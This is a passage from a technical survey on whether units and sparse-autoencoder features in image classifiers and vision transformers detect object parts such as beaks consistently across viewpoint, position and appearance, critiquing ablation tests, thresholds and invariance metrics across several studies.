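3. Replace the contents of the boxes with a heavily blurred copy of the picture, and run the network again.
4. If the unit has fallen below its threshold, accept the boxes. Otherwise lower the 60% cut-off by five points and repeat, down to 10%.
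5. If every attempt fails, start again with a heatmap from Score-CAM, which masks the picture in different ways and records how the unit responds.

A foreground detector then picks out the visible object inside the accepted boxes, and a person names the concept by looking at these shapes across many pictures. The coloured shape shown to the reader can therefore be smaller than the region that passed the test. Geng and colleagues did not test the shapes separately because the cue might lie in the outline or the surroundings, which the shapes leave out.

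In the original version, from March 2025, people outlined the regions, and the test filled them with noise instead of blur. It also checked whether the region alone was enough to keep the predicate active. The later version replaced the human outlines with the heatmap search, which makes the test much easier to run on many pictures, but it dropped the sufficiency check. That check matters for naming a part, because if blurring a box around a bird's head and chest switches a unit off, this shows only that the unit needed something in the box. Showing the head alone would test whether the head was enough.

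In a sample of 100 validation pictures, the current search switched off 116 of 129 predicates in ResNet-50 and 274 of 276 in ViT-Base. These success rates are less impressive than they look, because the search often blurred too much of the picture to show that a unit responds to a specific part, such as a beak. The median accepted region covered 46.3% of the picture in ResNet-50 and 24.0% in ViT-Base.

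Geng and colleagues ran a control in which boxes of about the same area were placed at random. In ResNet-50, this random search switched off 105 of 129 predicates, with a median area of 60.7%. Part of the reason is that both searches had up to 22 attempts per predicate. If each random box had only a 7% chance of success, independently of the others, at least one of 22 boxes would succeed about 80% of the time. Using the heatmaps does help the search find smaller regions and succeed more often. But random search also usually finds a region whose removal switches off the predicate, so showing that such a region exists is a weak result.

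### Units with several concepts

Some of the named units respond to more than one thing. The clearest example is unit 1878 in ResNet-50, which responds to both fox ears and church tops. In a picture of two foxes, it responded to both pairs of ears. Unit 170 also responds to fox ears, so several units can respond to the same concept, and blurring the ears can switch off more than one predicate.

Unit 489 responds to beaks in jays, vultures, kites and other birds. This is closer to the ideal of a unit that detects a single concept across species, even when their beaks look quite different. Unit 1916 responded to both the tail and the paws of a squirrel.

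According to Geng and colleagues, a unit may encode several concepts if removing either of two things switches it off. But suppose a unit responds to either tails or paws, and a picture shows both. Blurring the tail should leave the unit active, because the paws are still visible. If blurring either one switches it off, the unit probably adds up evidence from both and needs the two together to reach its threshold, which would make it a detector of a larger arrangement. A unit that responds to fox's ears and church tops is different, because these appear in separate pictures and each is enough to activate it.

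### What staying active shows

A selected unit is active in every training picture for which it was selected, because its threshold is its lowest value across those pictures. Its activity there is therefore not evidence of how well it keeps detecting the same thing as appearance changes. If one picture shows a jay upside down behind a branch and the unit's value is only 0.2, the threshold drops to 0.2 and the unit still counts as active. Adding training pictures can only lower the threshold or leave it unchanged.

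New pictures offer a better test, but still an easy one. When a unit was selected for a validation picture and already had a threshold for that class, it reached the threshold 97.4 to 98.9% of the time, depending on the network. If the threshold is the minimum of 100 values and validation pictures resemble training pictures, a new value has a 1 in 101 chance of being lower than all of them, so the unit should pass about 99% of the time whatever it detects. The high rates show that the thresholds carry over to new photographs of the same kind, but they are not evidence of invariance.

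Thresholds this low also make predicates active in many pictures that they do little to explain. For one class in ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, a predicate was active in 93.0% of the training pictures, but its unit was selected for only 9.3%. For another predicate, in ViT-Base, the figures were 78.1% and 10.0%. Such a unit may well detect something that nearly all pictures of the class share, but the threshold may also be so low that almost anything passes.

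The blur test has the same problem. With a threshold of 0.9, a unit that responds to a picture at 0.95 switches off after a drop of about 5%, which a slight disturbance almost anywhere in the picture could cause. A response of 2.6 has to drop by 65%, yet each case counts as one success. Reporting how far the response fell would be more informative than whether it fell below the threshold.

### Why invariance needs a false-alarm rate

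Any unit will look invariant if the threshold for counting it as active is low enough. For example, a unit might output 5 for a bird's head in profile, 1 for a head seen from the front, and anything from 0 to 2 for pictures without birds. At a threshold of 3, it is active only for the profile view. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes it active for both views, but also for many pictures without birds.

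The ablation test identifies a unit that is always active, because blurring doesn't turn the unit off. But the test can't distinguish a jay detector from a unit that responds to animals in general, since both would stay active for jays in every pose and turn off when the jay was blurred.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the same difficulty with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit for pets is active on the dogs and the cat. Four possible labels fit it as follows:

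| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The pictures that activate the unit fit both "pet" and "animal", so they can't show which label is right. Looking only at pictures of dogs would make "dog" seem correct. The IoU picks out the right label because it is lowered both by pictures that fit the label but don't activate the unit and by pictures that activate the unit but don't fit the label.

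They turned this into a test of 18 ways of scoring a label. They took a good label for a unit, doubled the number of pictures it covered by adding random wrong ones, and checked whether the score fell. The share of activating pictures that fit the label, which is what people judge when they look through a unit's top pictures, did not fall for any unit, while IoU fell for 99.8% of them. In the reverse test, which deleted half of the correct labels, IoU fell for 93.6%. Only five scores passed both tests: IoU, the closely related F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the failures occurred with rare concepts, because the many pictures that neither contain the concept nor activate the unit outweigh the mistakes. Plain accuracy failed for this reason even though it stabilized fastest in Yan and colleagues' simulations, so a very stable score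 can still be a poor measure of a label.

Geng and colleagues evaluate each predicate only on pictures that the network assigns to the predicate's own class. They therefore report no false-alarm rate, and their results can't distinguish the two imaginary predicates below. Suppose that 3,000 of the 50,000 validation pictures show a beak:

| Predicate | Active with a beak | Active without a beak | Share of active pictures that show a beak | IoU |
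|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2,850 of 3,000 (95%) | 470 of 47,000 (1%) | 86% | 0.82 |
| Loose | 2,850 of 3,000 (95%) | 9,400 of 47,000 (20%) | 23% | 0.23 |

Both stay active for 95% of beaks, whatever the pose or species. Only the strict one deserves the name "beak detector".

In 2020, Bau and colleagues found that unit 150 in their scene classifier matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, although no class in the training set was called "airplane". They then tested the unit on ImageNet pictures, which the network had never seen, using a single threshold on the unit's activation to separate the two airplane classes from all the others. The balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on airplanes and on everything else, was 85.6%. This is much stronger evidence than the IoU, since the test used new pictures and counted false alarms.

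Even so, balanced accuracy makes a detector of something rare look better than it is. If the unit were equally accurate on pictures with and without airplanes, it would respond to about 86 of the 100 airplanes in ImageNet's validation set and to about 7,200 of the 49,900 other pictures. Only about 1% of the pictures that activated it would show an airplane. Raw counts are more useful than any single score for judging a claim of invariance, and the pictures without the target should include difficult ones. For a beak unit, these might be claws, pencil tips and birds with their heads turned away.

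### Artefacts of blur and noise

An ablation test replaces part of a picture, such as a bird's beak, and measures whether the unit's activation falls. Because the edited picture is unlike a real photograph, a fall may be due to the missing beak or to the replacement disturbing the network.

As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, blur removes fine detail but keeps some of the coarse structure, and it can create artificial edges where the box meets the rest of the picture. A unit that responds to the broad triangular shape of a church top might stay active after blurring because the triangle is still visible. The search would then move on to larger boxes, or fail, even if the first box had been in the right place. Noise destroys the coarse shape too, but it adds a strong texture. A unit for fur or gravel might respond to that texture and stay active after its real object has gone. Other units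 might stop responding because the noise disrupts earlier layers.

Fixing the region in advance avoids much of this. A researcher could mark the beak, blur it, and record how far the unit's value falls, then do the same with a region of equal size elsewhere on the bird and another in the background. Repeating all three tests with noise and with a patch from a different photograph would show whether the result depends on what replaces the region. If the value falls by 70% for the beak and 10% for the other regions with every replacement, an artefact is an unlikely explanation. Keeping only the beak and replacing everything else, as in the March 2025 version's sufficiency check, would then show whether the unit's response depends on the rest of the bird.

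## Measuring whether a unit survives a change of viewpoint

To test whether a unit keeps responding when the viewpoint changes, a researcher needs pictures of known objects from known angles and a way to score how much the response changes between them. Blurring a bird's beak can show that the unit depends on the beak in one picture, but not whether it would respond as strongly if the bird turned its head.

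### A grid of categories and viewpoints

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, defined such scores for convolutional networks (CNNs). They start from pictures of N categories, each seen from N viewpoints. For each unit, they make a grid with one row per category and one column per viewpoint, and fill each cell with the unit's average response to all pictures of that category from that viewpoint. The unit's preferred category is the one whose row has the highest total.

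Selectivity compares a, the mean of the preferred row, with b, the mean of all the other cells:

S = (a − b) / (a + b)

Invariance to viewpoint uses only the preferred row:

I = 1 − (highest value − lowest value)

A third score, specialization, is √(S × I), so it is zero if either S or I is zero. For example, S is zero for a unit that is always on.

Here are the grids of two imaginary units, with three categories and three viewpoints:

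| | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A, preferred category | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Unit A, second category | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Unit A, third category | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unit B, preferred category | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unit B, second category | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unit B, third category | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For unit A, a is 0.8 and b is 0.133, so S = 0.667 / 0.933 = 0.71. The values in its preferred row range from 0.7 to 0.9, so I = 0.80, and its specialization is 0.76. For unit B, a is 0.367 and b is 0.05, so S = 0.317 / 0.417 = 0.76. The values in its preferred row range from 0.1 to 0.9, so I = 0.20, and its specialization is 0.39.

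Unit B is the more selective of the two because it hardly responds to other categories. But it is much worse at detecting the same object across viewpoints, since it loses most of its response when the object turns.

Swapping rows and columns gives the selectivity and invariance scores for viewpoint. A unit that responds to any car seen from the front has high selectivity for viewpoint and high invariance to category. Madan and colleagues call a unit a category unit if it is more selective for category than for viewpoint, and a viewpoint unit otherwise.

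### What the scores can hide

Before computing the scores, Madan and colleagues rescale each unit's grid so that its lowest cell is 0 and its highest is 1, a step the example leaves out. Rescaling raises unit A's specialization from 0.76 to 0.83 and lowers unit B's from 0.39 to 0.24, so unit A still scores higher.

Stretching distorts the scores more when a unit hardly distinguishes between categories. Suppose a unit averages 0.52 for its preferred category from every angle and 0.50 for everything else. Without stretching, S is 0.02. With stretching, the preferred row becomes all ones and the rest of the grid all zeros, so S, I and specialization all equal 1. Publishing the unstretched averages next to the scores would let readers spot such a unit.

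Selectivity also becomes easier to achieve as the number of categories grows. For example, a unit might average 0.8 for its preferred category, 0.8 for each of ten unrelated ones, and zero for the other 989 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Then b is 0.008 and S is 0.98, although the unit responds equally to eleven categories. As with the earlier false-alarm problem, the remedy is to count how many pictures without the target activate the unit.

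Invariance depends only on the views with the highest and lowest responses in the preferred row. Adding views can lower it but never raise it, as long as the scale and the preferred category stay the same. A score of 0.8 over five views between front and side is therefore not comparable with 0.8 over a full turn. Each cell is an average over pictures, so a value of 0.5 could mean that every picture gives 0.5, or that half give 1 and half give 0.

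### Training on some views and testing on others

Madan and colleagues developed the scores to study whether networks can recognise unfamiliar combinations of object and viewpoint. An example is whether a network that has seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side can recognise a Thunderbird from the side.

To control the images each network received, they built Biased-Cars, a set of 15,000 realistic rendered street scenes with five car models. The horizontal viewing angle runs from front to side in five bins of 18 degrees, which gives 25 combinations of model and viewpoint. Car colour, lighting and background vary, and other objects sometimes hide part of the car. They also used photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle at six horizontal angles from iLab-2M, a collection of two million pictures of toys on a turntable.

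For Biased-Cars, the researchers held out five combinations, one in each row and column of the grid. They then trained networks on different numbers of the remaining 20 combinations, always using 3,400 pictures in total. There were therefore about 340 pictures of each combination when a network was trained on 10 of them, and about 170 when it was trained on all 20.

Training on more combinations made the networks more accurate on the held-out ones, even though the amount of data stayed the same. Accuracy on new pictures of familiar combinations fell somewhat, because the task had become more varied. Accuracy on the held-out combinations still rose when Madan and colleagues started with the closest angles and added more distant ones later. This suggests that the networks improved not just because a larger set of combinations is more likely to include angles close to the held-out ones.

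The networks were trained to classify both category and viewpoint. The *shared* design used the same convolutional layers for both tasks, while the *separate* design used a different network for each. Separate networks did much better on held-out combinations of category and viewpoint for all five types of convolutional network. Shared networks did as well or slightly better on combinations seen in training. Size does not explain the gap, since separate networks did better than shared ones with eight times as many neurons.

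The median specialization score in the last convolutional layer also rose with the number of combinations and was higher in separate networks. Invariance changed much more than selectivity did. Madan and colleagues suggest that a shared layer has to preserve viewpoint information for one task, which makes it harder for its units to become invariant to viewpoint for the other. An ordinary ImageNet classifier isn't trained to predict viewpoint, so in this respect it is more like the separate network trained only on category.

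They state in the abstract that specialization facilitates generalization to new combinations, but acknowledge in an appendix that the evidence is correlational. Varied data and separate networks might improve accuracy in some other way and raise specialization as a side effect. The two measurements also overlap, because the grid covers all combinations, including the held-out ones. If a network fails to recognise a Thunderbird from the side, its Thunderbird units are probably weak in that cell, which lowers their invariance. Some correlation would therefore appear even if specialized units had no special role in generalization.

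A causal test would set the most specialized units to zero and measure how much accuracy falls on held-out combinations, then repeat this with an equal number of units that are just as active but less specialized. If removing the specialized units did not lower accuracy more, that would be evidence against the explanation.

Cars and toy vehicles are also rigid, which makes "viewpoint" easy to define. A bird can turn its head while its body stays still, so for a bird's-head unit, the columns of the grid should be angles of the head relative to the camera. Most image datasets do not record these angles.

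### Pooling units that each prefer one view

A network can build a highly invariant unit from units that have very little invariance. In InceptionV1's dog-head circuit, two mirrored pathways run through three layers, one detecting left-facing heads and the other right-facing heads. Each pathway has negative connections to the other, so strong evidence for a left-facing head suppresses the right-facing units. A later unit has positive connections from both pathways, a pattern that Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases".

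A simplified formula shows what the negative connections add. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

response = ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L)

A left-facing head with L = 4 and R = 0 gives 4, and so does its mirror image. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts that fits both directions equally well, with L = 4 and R = 4, gives 0. Adding L and R instead would give the jumble 8, twice the response to a real head.

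The formula also shows the limits of pooling two cases. A head facing the camera might give L = 2 and R = 2, and the response would again be 0. The real circuit is less strict, and the parts of a head can also influence the later unit more directly. But a unit that pools over views can only cover the views that its inputs cover, so if no earlier unit responds to heads seen from above, adding up the others will not help.

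Olah and colleagues found that the circuit also tracks the head's position. The later unit's positive weights extend in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so the snouts end up at the same point. They based this account on the weights and on pictures that excite the units, and left testing the circuit by editing its weights to later work. They gave no invariance score for the dog-head unit, so it is unclear how evenly it responds across angles.

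### Units that respond alike to mirror images

The left and right profiles of a face are a special case because they are roughly mirror images. In a part of the macaque brain called AL, many neurons respond about equally to the two profiles but differently to the front view. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (2024), Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in image classifiers.

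They rendered 225 three-dimensional objects, 25 from each of nine categories, from nine angles between one profile and the other. For each object, they measured how much a layer's activity differed between every pair of views. Their index is high if the activity for one view differs from the activity for any other view about as much as it differs from the activity for the other view's mirror image. The index describes a whole layer's response to an object, not a single unit's.

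In AlexNet, the index for faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals was below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers. It rose above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer, where each unit receives input from every position in the image. Cars and boats had high values from the start, probably because their fronts and backs also look roughly alike. Values for fruits and flowers, which have no clear left and right halves, stayed low.

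Farzmahdi and colleagues explain the jump in two steps:

1. The last convolutional layers become approximately equivariant to reflection, so mirroring the picture mirrors the feature maps.
2. The next layer pools over positions. Averaging ignores the order of positions, so the mirrored picture gives the same result as the original.

For example, suppose one row of a channel's feature map is (0, 0, 6) for a nose in right profile. If the channel is equivariant to reflection, the mirrored picture gives (6, 0, 0), and the average is 2 in both cases. The network has to learn the equivariance, because a filter that matches only right-pointing noses would give (0, 0, 0) for the mirrored picture. Replacing AlexNet's first fully connected layer with plain averaging left the mirror tuning almost unchanged. The final channels of ResNet-50 go through the same kind of averaging, and the index peaked there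 too.

The strongest evidence for this account comes from training the same small network on different tasks. A network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle responded similarly to mirrored views of faces, although human faces were not one of its training categories. A network trained on house numbers showed little of this mirror tuning, since most digits are not symmetric. Farzmahdi and colleagues then mirrored half of the digit pictures. The tuning appeared when a mirrored 7 was still labeled as a 7, but largely disappeared when the mirrored digits were labeled as ten new classes, although the pictures were the same. Unlike the link between specialization and accuracy, this is experimental evidence of a cause, namely that the need to ignore left and right produces the tuning.

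The mirror tuning depended mostly on local details. Farzmahdi and colleagues picked 225 units with strong mirror tuning and found the pixels that mattered most to each. Keeping only those pixels preserved the tuning, and greying them out destroyed it. Shuffling the retained patches broke up the object's overall shape but largely preserved the tuning. So a unit can respond equally to both profiles of a face without being sensitive to how the face's parts are arranged. The dog-head circuit seems to avoid a similar problem, responding to a jumble of parts.

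Mirror tuning is also only a partial form of invariance, because it links the left and right profiles to each other but not to the front view. It therefore can't explain how ResNet-50's unit 1890 could respond to birds' heads seen from both the front and the side.

ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt had such a peak, but the vision transformer that Farzmahdi and colleagues tested did not. This does not show that the transformer is less invariant, because the index is near zero both for a layer that distinguishes mirrored views and for one that responds the same to every view. The networks were also not matched for training.

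### When an SAE splits a concept by pose

Because an SAE can split a concept by pose, its features may need scoring as a group. Suppose a model represents beaks from every side, but its SAE learns three features:

| Feature | Left profile | Front | Right profile | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak facing left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beak facing forward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Beak facing right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
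| Highest of the three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each feature alone has an invariance of 0, but taking the highest activation of the three gives a perfect score. The researcher should choose which features to combine on one set of pictures and score the combination on another, because a group chosen and scored on the same pictures can easily look more invariant than it is. The researcher should also check for false alarms, which can add up across features. If each feature is wrongly active in 2% of pictures without a beak, the combination could be wrongly active in up to 6%.

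Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, change the SAE itself. If the picture rotates and the model's activations x change, an ordinary SAE may need a new set of feature directions d(i), with their own strengths z(i), for the same content. Erdogan and Lucic assume that the strengths stay the same while a single matrix M transforms all the directions:

upright picture: x ≈ z(1)·d(1) + z(2)·d(2) + …

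rotated picture: Mx ≈ z(1)·M d(1) + z(2)·M d(2) + …

The researchers train the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and M independently. In one version of the SAE's training, it receives the activations for a rotated picture and has to reconstruct those for the upright one, which pushes it to use the same features for both. They fit M to predict how the activations change when the picture turns by 90 degrees, so applying M twice predicts the change for a 180-degree turn.

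They tested whether one matrix was enough on synthetic pictures of simple shapes, using a convolutional network, a fully connected network and an ImageNet-trained vision transformer. In all three, the learned transformation explained more than 97% of the variance in the rotated pictures' activations. Simple classifiers also answered questions about the shapes more accurately when they used the equivariant SAE's output than when they used the output of other SAEs.

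In an artificial model with known features, the equivariant SAE recovered the true features better than ordinary SAEs when there were many features, even though its reconstructions were worse. An ordinary SAE can reduce its error with directions that match no true feature but help reconstruct several orientations. If the data contain many rotated copies, matching two SAEs on reconstruction quality to make a comparison fair may therefore favour the one whose features are less meaningful.

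The method handles rotations and flips of the two-dimensional image, which neither hide nor reveal anything. But when a bird turns its head, one eye may disappear and the other come into view. No fixed matrix can predict the colour of feathers that the first image did not show, although one might still predict changes in features that both views share.

Erdogan and Lucic also train their SAE to be invariant. If one of its features responds equally to a shape at every angle, the model's activations contain enough information to identify the shape at every angle. But the model itself may still lack a unit that combines these views, since the SAE's small two-layer encoder could be combining them.

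### Tying concepts to a three-dimensional object

*Escaping Plato's Cave* (Pham, Schiele and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAVE, a classifier designed to be consistent across views. It represents each class, such as "bicycle", as a three-dimensional box with feature vectors on its surface. Each training picture has a label giving the object's pose, which CAVE uses to project the box onto the picture. It then aligns each surface vector with the features that a ResNet-50 computes at the matching spot. A front wheel seen from the left and one seen from ahead can therefore train the same part of the box.

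The surface has many vectors, so Pham and colleagues group similar ones and treat the average of each group as a concept. CAVE can then classify a new picture without a pose label. It compares the ResNet's features at each position with the concepts of all classes and finds the best match. It adds the similarity of each match to the score of that concept's class, then picks the class with the highest total.

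The CAVE paper measures consistency by tracing each concept's contribution back to the pixels and mapping it onto a detailed 3D model of the object. A concept that falls on the front wheel in one picture and the saddle in another gets a high score, so lower is better. CAVE scored 1.053, 16% below the best of nine other methods for obtaining concepts, which scored between 1.253 and 1.508.

CAVE was also more accurate when something hid part of the object:

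| Share hidden | CAVE | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| 20–40% | 96.9% | 90.7% |
| 40–60% | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| 60–80% | 54.7% | 50.1% |

However, another method did slightly better than CAVE, at 83.6% against 81.4%, on pictures with unusual poses, shapes, textures, surroundings or weather. CAVE's concepts also spread over more of the human-labelled parts than those of several competitors. Pham and colleagues argue that this measure can be unfair, because a sensible "wheel" concept scores worse if the labels separate rims from tyres.

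CAVE shows that a classifier can have concepts that stay on the same part of an object as it turns, and that this need not reduce accuracy. It cannot show whether an ordinary ResNet-50 has such concepts, because CAVE relies on pose labels and the box to tie its concepts to places on the object. The box fits a bus better than a bird with its wings open. The need for pose labels also limits where CAVE can be used, though pose-estimation software could supply them.

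### Matching the same part in two pictures

Ordinary pretrained transformers have no such 3D model, but researchers can test whether their patch tokens can be used to match a part across pictures. *SOCO* (Dünkel, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of this kind, with 4,000 photographs covering 100 categories of animals, vehicles, furniture and hand-held objects. The researchers mark a point in one picture, such as the centre of a wheel, take the model's feature vector there, and find the most similar vector in a second picture. The match is correct if its distance from the true corresponding point is at most 10% of the longer side of the object's bounding box. The models get no extra training.

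The test has three levels. At the easiest level, any part of the right kind counts, so one wheel can match any other. The next level requires the same part, such as the front left wheel. The hardest requires the same part on an object from a related category, such as matching the front left wheel of a car to that of a bus.

| Model | Same kind of part | Same part | Same part, different category |
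|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 78.9% | 60.4% | 54.9% |
| DINOv3 | 69.7% | 55.5% | 49.4% |
| DINO, the original version | 43.8% | 30.6% | 23.9% |
| CLIP | 25.2% | 16.2% | 11.4% |

DINOv2 finds the right kind of part nearly four times out of five in photographs of different individuals from varied viewpoints. Its score drops by 18.5 points when it has to find the correct copy of a repeated part. For furniture, which has many similar legs, it drops by 32 points, from 77.5% to 45.5%. Confusing left and right may not matter for a beak detector, because a bird has only one beak, but a unit said to track a car's front left wheel would need to distinguish that wheel from the other three.

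Dünkel and colleagues also tested this confusion separately by letting each model choose only among the visible copies of a part. Random guessing would be right 41.2% of the time. DINOv2 scored 71.9% and DINOv3 76.0%, so their features carry some information about where a part sits on the object, but not enough to pick the right copy reliably. DINOv3 did better here despite its lower scores in the table, which suggests that recognising a part and locating it within the object are partly separate abilities.

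These percentages average over pairs with small and large differences in viewpoint, and the individual objects also differ, so a failure could come from the angle, the object's shape or its colour. Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) controlled the angle in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*. They used photographs of household objects, toys and food from 15 categories, at seven angles from 0 to 90 degrees. They stored patch features from some of these angles in a memory bank, along with the patches' labels. To label a patch in a new view, they found its 30 nearest neighbours in the bank and combined their labels. The score is the average IoU over the 15 categories and the background.

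In the easy condition, the bank held views at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, so every test view was within 15 degrees of one of them. In the extreme condition, it held only the view at 0 degrees.

| Model | Easy | Extreme | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 4% |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 5% |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 7% |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 | 12% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 15% |
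| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 | 23% |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 31% |

SigLIP2 and TIPS, like CLIP, learn from pictures and text, while C-RADIOv2 learns to imitate several other models. Part of the drop may come from the less varied reference pictures in the extreme condition. To separate this from the effect of the angle, Lilova and colleagues kept the single reference view and compared accuracy across test angles. Accuracy fell fastest at the first small turns and then levelled off. Only TIPS lost more than 10% of its starting score in a single 15-degree step, between 15 and 30 degrees. DINOv3 never lost more than about 2% in a step.

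These results make transformers look more robust than they are at tracking parts. The labels cover whole objects, so a patch on a toy cow's ear counts as correct if its neighbours come from the cow's leg. CLIP, for example, labels whole objects from new angles nearly as well as DINOv2, but it finds the right kind of part in only a quarter of cases in the test by Dünkel and colleagues. The reference and test views also show the same objects, so a match can rely on one toy's particular colours.

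Scores also depend on how a model was trained, so DINOv2's high scores are weak evidence of how well a transformer trained only to classify labelled pictures would do. Geng and colleagues compared that kind of transformer with ResNet-50. The fine-tuning method in *Spec$^2$R* (2026) improves how well such classifiers match parts. It raised the accuracy of one of them, DeiT-III, by up to 7.6 points on a standard test, but DeiT-III still did worse than the original DINO. DeiT-Distilled, another supervised transformer, overtook DINO on most measures after the same fine-tuning.

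*FAST* (2026) reports similarly mixed results when a pretrained transformer compares two views directly. The model's attention was often close to the correct region in the other view, even though the model had never trained on pairs of images. Accurate matching still required training on the task.

All these tests compare whole feature vectors, which may contain hundreds of numbers, so their results don't directly show how single units behave. A model can match two beaks because many numbers in their vectors are slightly similar, even if no single unit tracks beaks. A model might also have an excellent beak unit and still fail to match beaks, because the rest of the vector changes with lighting or pose and outweighs that unit. CLIP's low score therefore doesn't rule out units that track parts.

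The marked points in SOCO could help settle this. A researcher could measure how strongly each SAE feature activates at every marked beak, group the values by head angle, and do the same for eyes, claws and other parts. This would fill in Madan and colleagues' grid, with parts rather than whole objects as the rows. A feature with high values across the beak row and low values elsewhere would be a beak detector that survives a change of viewpoint.

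## Testing changes in colour, shape and position

When a bird turns its head, the outline, shading and position of its beak change together. By editing a photograph, a researcher can alter only one of these and measure how much the response of a beak-detecting unit changes. A simpler method is to collect pictures that activate the unit and see how much they vary. A more ambitious method uses an algorithm to search for the largest change that leaves the response intact, which can reveal tolerances that nobody thought to test.

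### Collecting pictures that activate the unit

In the March 2025 version of VisionLogic, Geng and colleagues relied on collected pictures and compared their units with human vision, which copes with large differences in colour and shape. But their two examples, unit 1890 for birds' heads and unit 1878 for church tops, involve differences in pose, form and size, not colour. The three pictures shown for each unit were chosen as illustrations and do not measure how reliably it detects the part. The later version omits these examples from its main text, and its appendices cover implementation, how often the network uses each unit and a study with human participants.

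Even a random sample of three pictures would be weak evidence, because a unit that missed half of all birds' heads would still respond to all three one time in eight. These pictures were not a random sample. The masking test needs a unit that is active before the mask and inactive after it, so the figure could not include a picture in which the unit missed the head.

Choosing test images by concept, instead of by how strongly they activate the unit, would make it possible to measure how often the unit responds to that concept. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures of churches. Suppose that 30 show a pointed spire and 20 show a dome, and that the unit is active for 27 of the spires and 4 of the domes. It then responds to 90% of the spires and 20% of the domes, so "spire" describes it much better than "church top". But a figure with one spire and two of the four domes that activate the unit would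 make it look as if the shape of the roof made no difference.

Vision transformers have similar examples. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes an SAE feature, about halfway through a ViT-Base, that detects the foreheads of various animals despite differences in their appearance. The model's training labels include animals but not foreheads, so the feature is not simply a copy of a class. But the evidence is again the pictures and patches that activate the feature most, which leaves out any foreheads it fails to detect.

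### A corner that straddles two patches

The same survey reports that one feature in the transformer's earliest layer responds to L-shaped corners only if they line up well with the patch grid. If a patch boundary cuts through a corner, the feature does not activate.

This is probably because each patch starts out as a separate token, so when a corner straddles two patches, each token represents only part of it. Attention can combine the parts, but little of this has happened in the earliest layer.

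Whether such a feature looks sensitive to position therefore depends on the size of the shift. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, moving the picture by 16 pixels puts the same pixels into the neighbouring patch, and only the position vector differs. Moving it by 8 pixels may split the corner between patches, a problem that a test would miss if it moved objects only in steps of 16 pixels. A corner of 8 by 8 pixels fits inside a single patch in 9 × 9 = 81 of the 256 possible alignments, or 32%.

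Some features in this transformer encode position. In the early layers, each fires mostly on one row, column or patch, and in deeper layers each responds over a more diffuse area. Together they cover the whole image. Similarly, each curve feature in the second layer responds to curves at a particular angle, and the group covers all angles, much like InceptionV1's curve detectors. So if a single feature stops responding when an object moves or rotates, the transformer may still detect the object through another feature.

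### Moving one part of a picture

An edited photograph differs from the original only where someone changed it, which avoids the many other differences between two separate photographs. To test position, Geng and colleagues shifted a fox's ears across three pictures, and unit 170 of ResNet-50 stayed active in all of them. Unit 1916 switched off when they moved a squirrel's tail away from its original place. They concluded that some units appear to be invariant to location and others are not.

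The two units may differ less than they appear to, because each was tested with only one series of pictures and the result was recorded only as "on" or "off". As in the blur test, a unit that starts just above its threshold can switch off after a drop in activation that would leave another unit on.

The tail result is still puzzling, because both units are averages over all positions, and averaging is supposed to make position irrelevant.

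### What averaging over positions guarantees

Averaging a unit's values across the feature map gives exactly the same result after a shift, as long as nothing relevant leaves the frame and the image moves by a whole number of grid steps. Neighbouring positions on ResNet-50's final grid are 32 pixels apart, so a 10-pixel shift can change the values as well as their positions. Padding can also change the values. The network treats the area beyond the image's edge as zeros, so an object near the edge has different surroundings from one in the middle.

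The condition that matters most for the squirrel is that everything must move together. Imagine a channel whose value A(u) at position u is high only where it finds a tail with a body immediately to its left:

A(u) = ReLU( tail(u) + body(u − 1) − 1 )

Here tail(u) and body(u) are 1 where the network finds that part and 0 elsewhere. On a single row of seven positions, the channel behaves like this:

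| Picture | Body at | Tail at | Feature map | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0.14 |
| Whole squirrel moved | 4 | 5 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0.14 |
| Only the tail moved | 2 | 5 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

Averaging keeps the unit's response stable when the whole squirrel moves, but not when the tail moves away from the squirrel, because the unit then has no activity to average.

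Unit 1916 may work this way, with the squirrel's paws in place of the body. The editing itself could also cause some of the drop. Moving the tail covers whatever was in its new place, leaves a gap in its old one and can add artificial edges. Moving an equally large piece of background would show how much of the drop comes from the editing.

If the rest of the fox stayed where it was, averaging alone can't explain why unit 170 passed. The unit's response would also have to depend little on what surrounds the ears, as one would hope for in a part detector.

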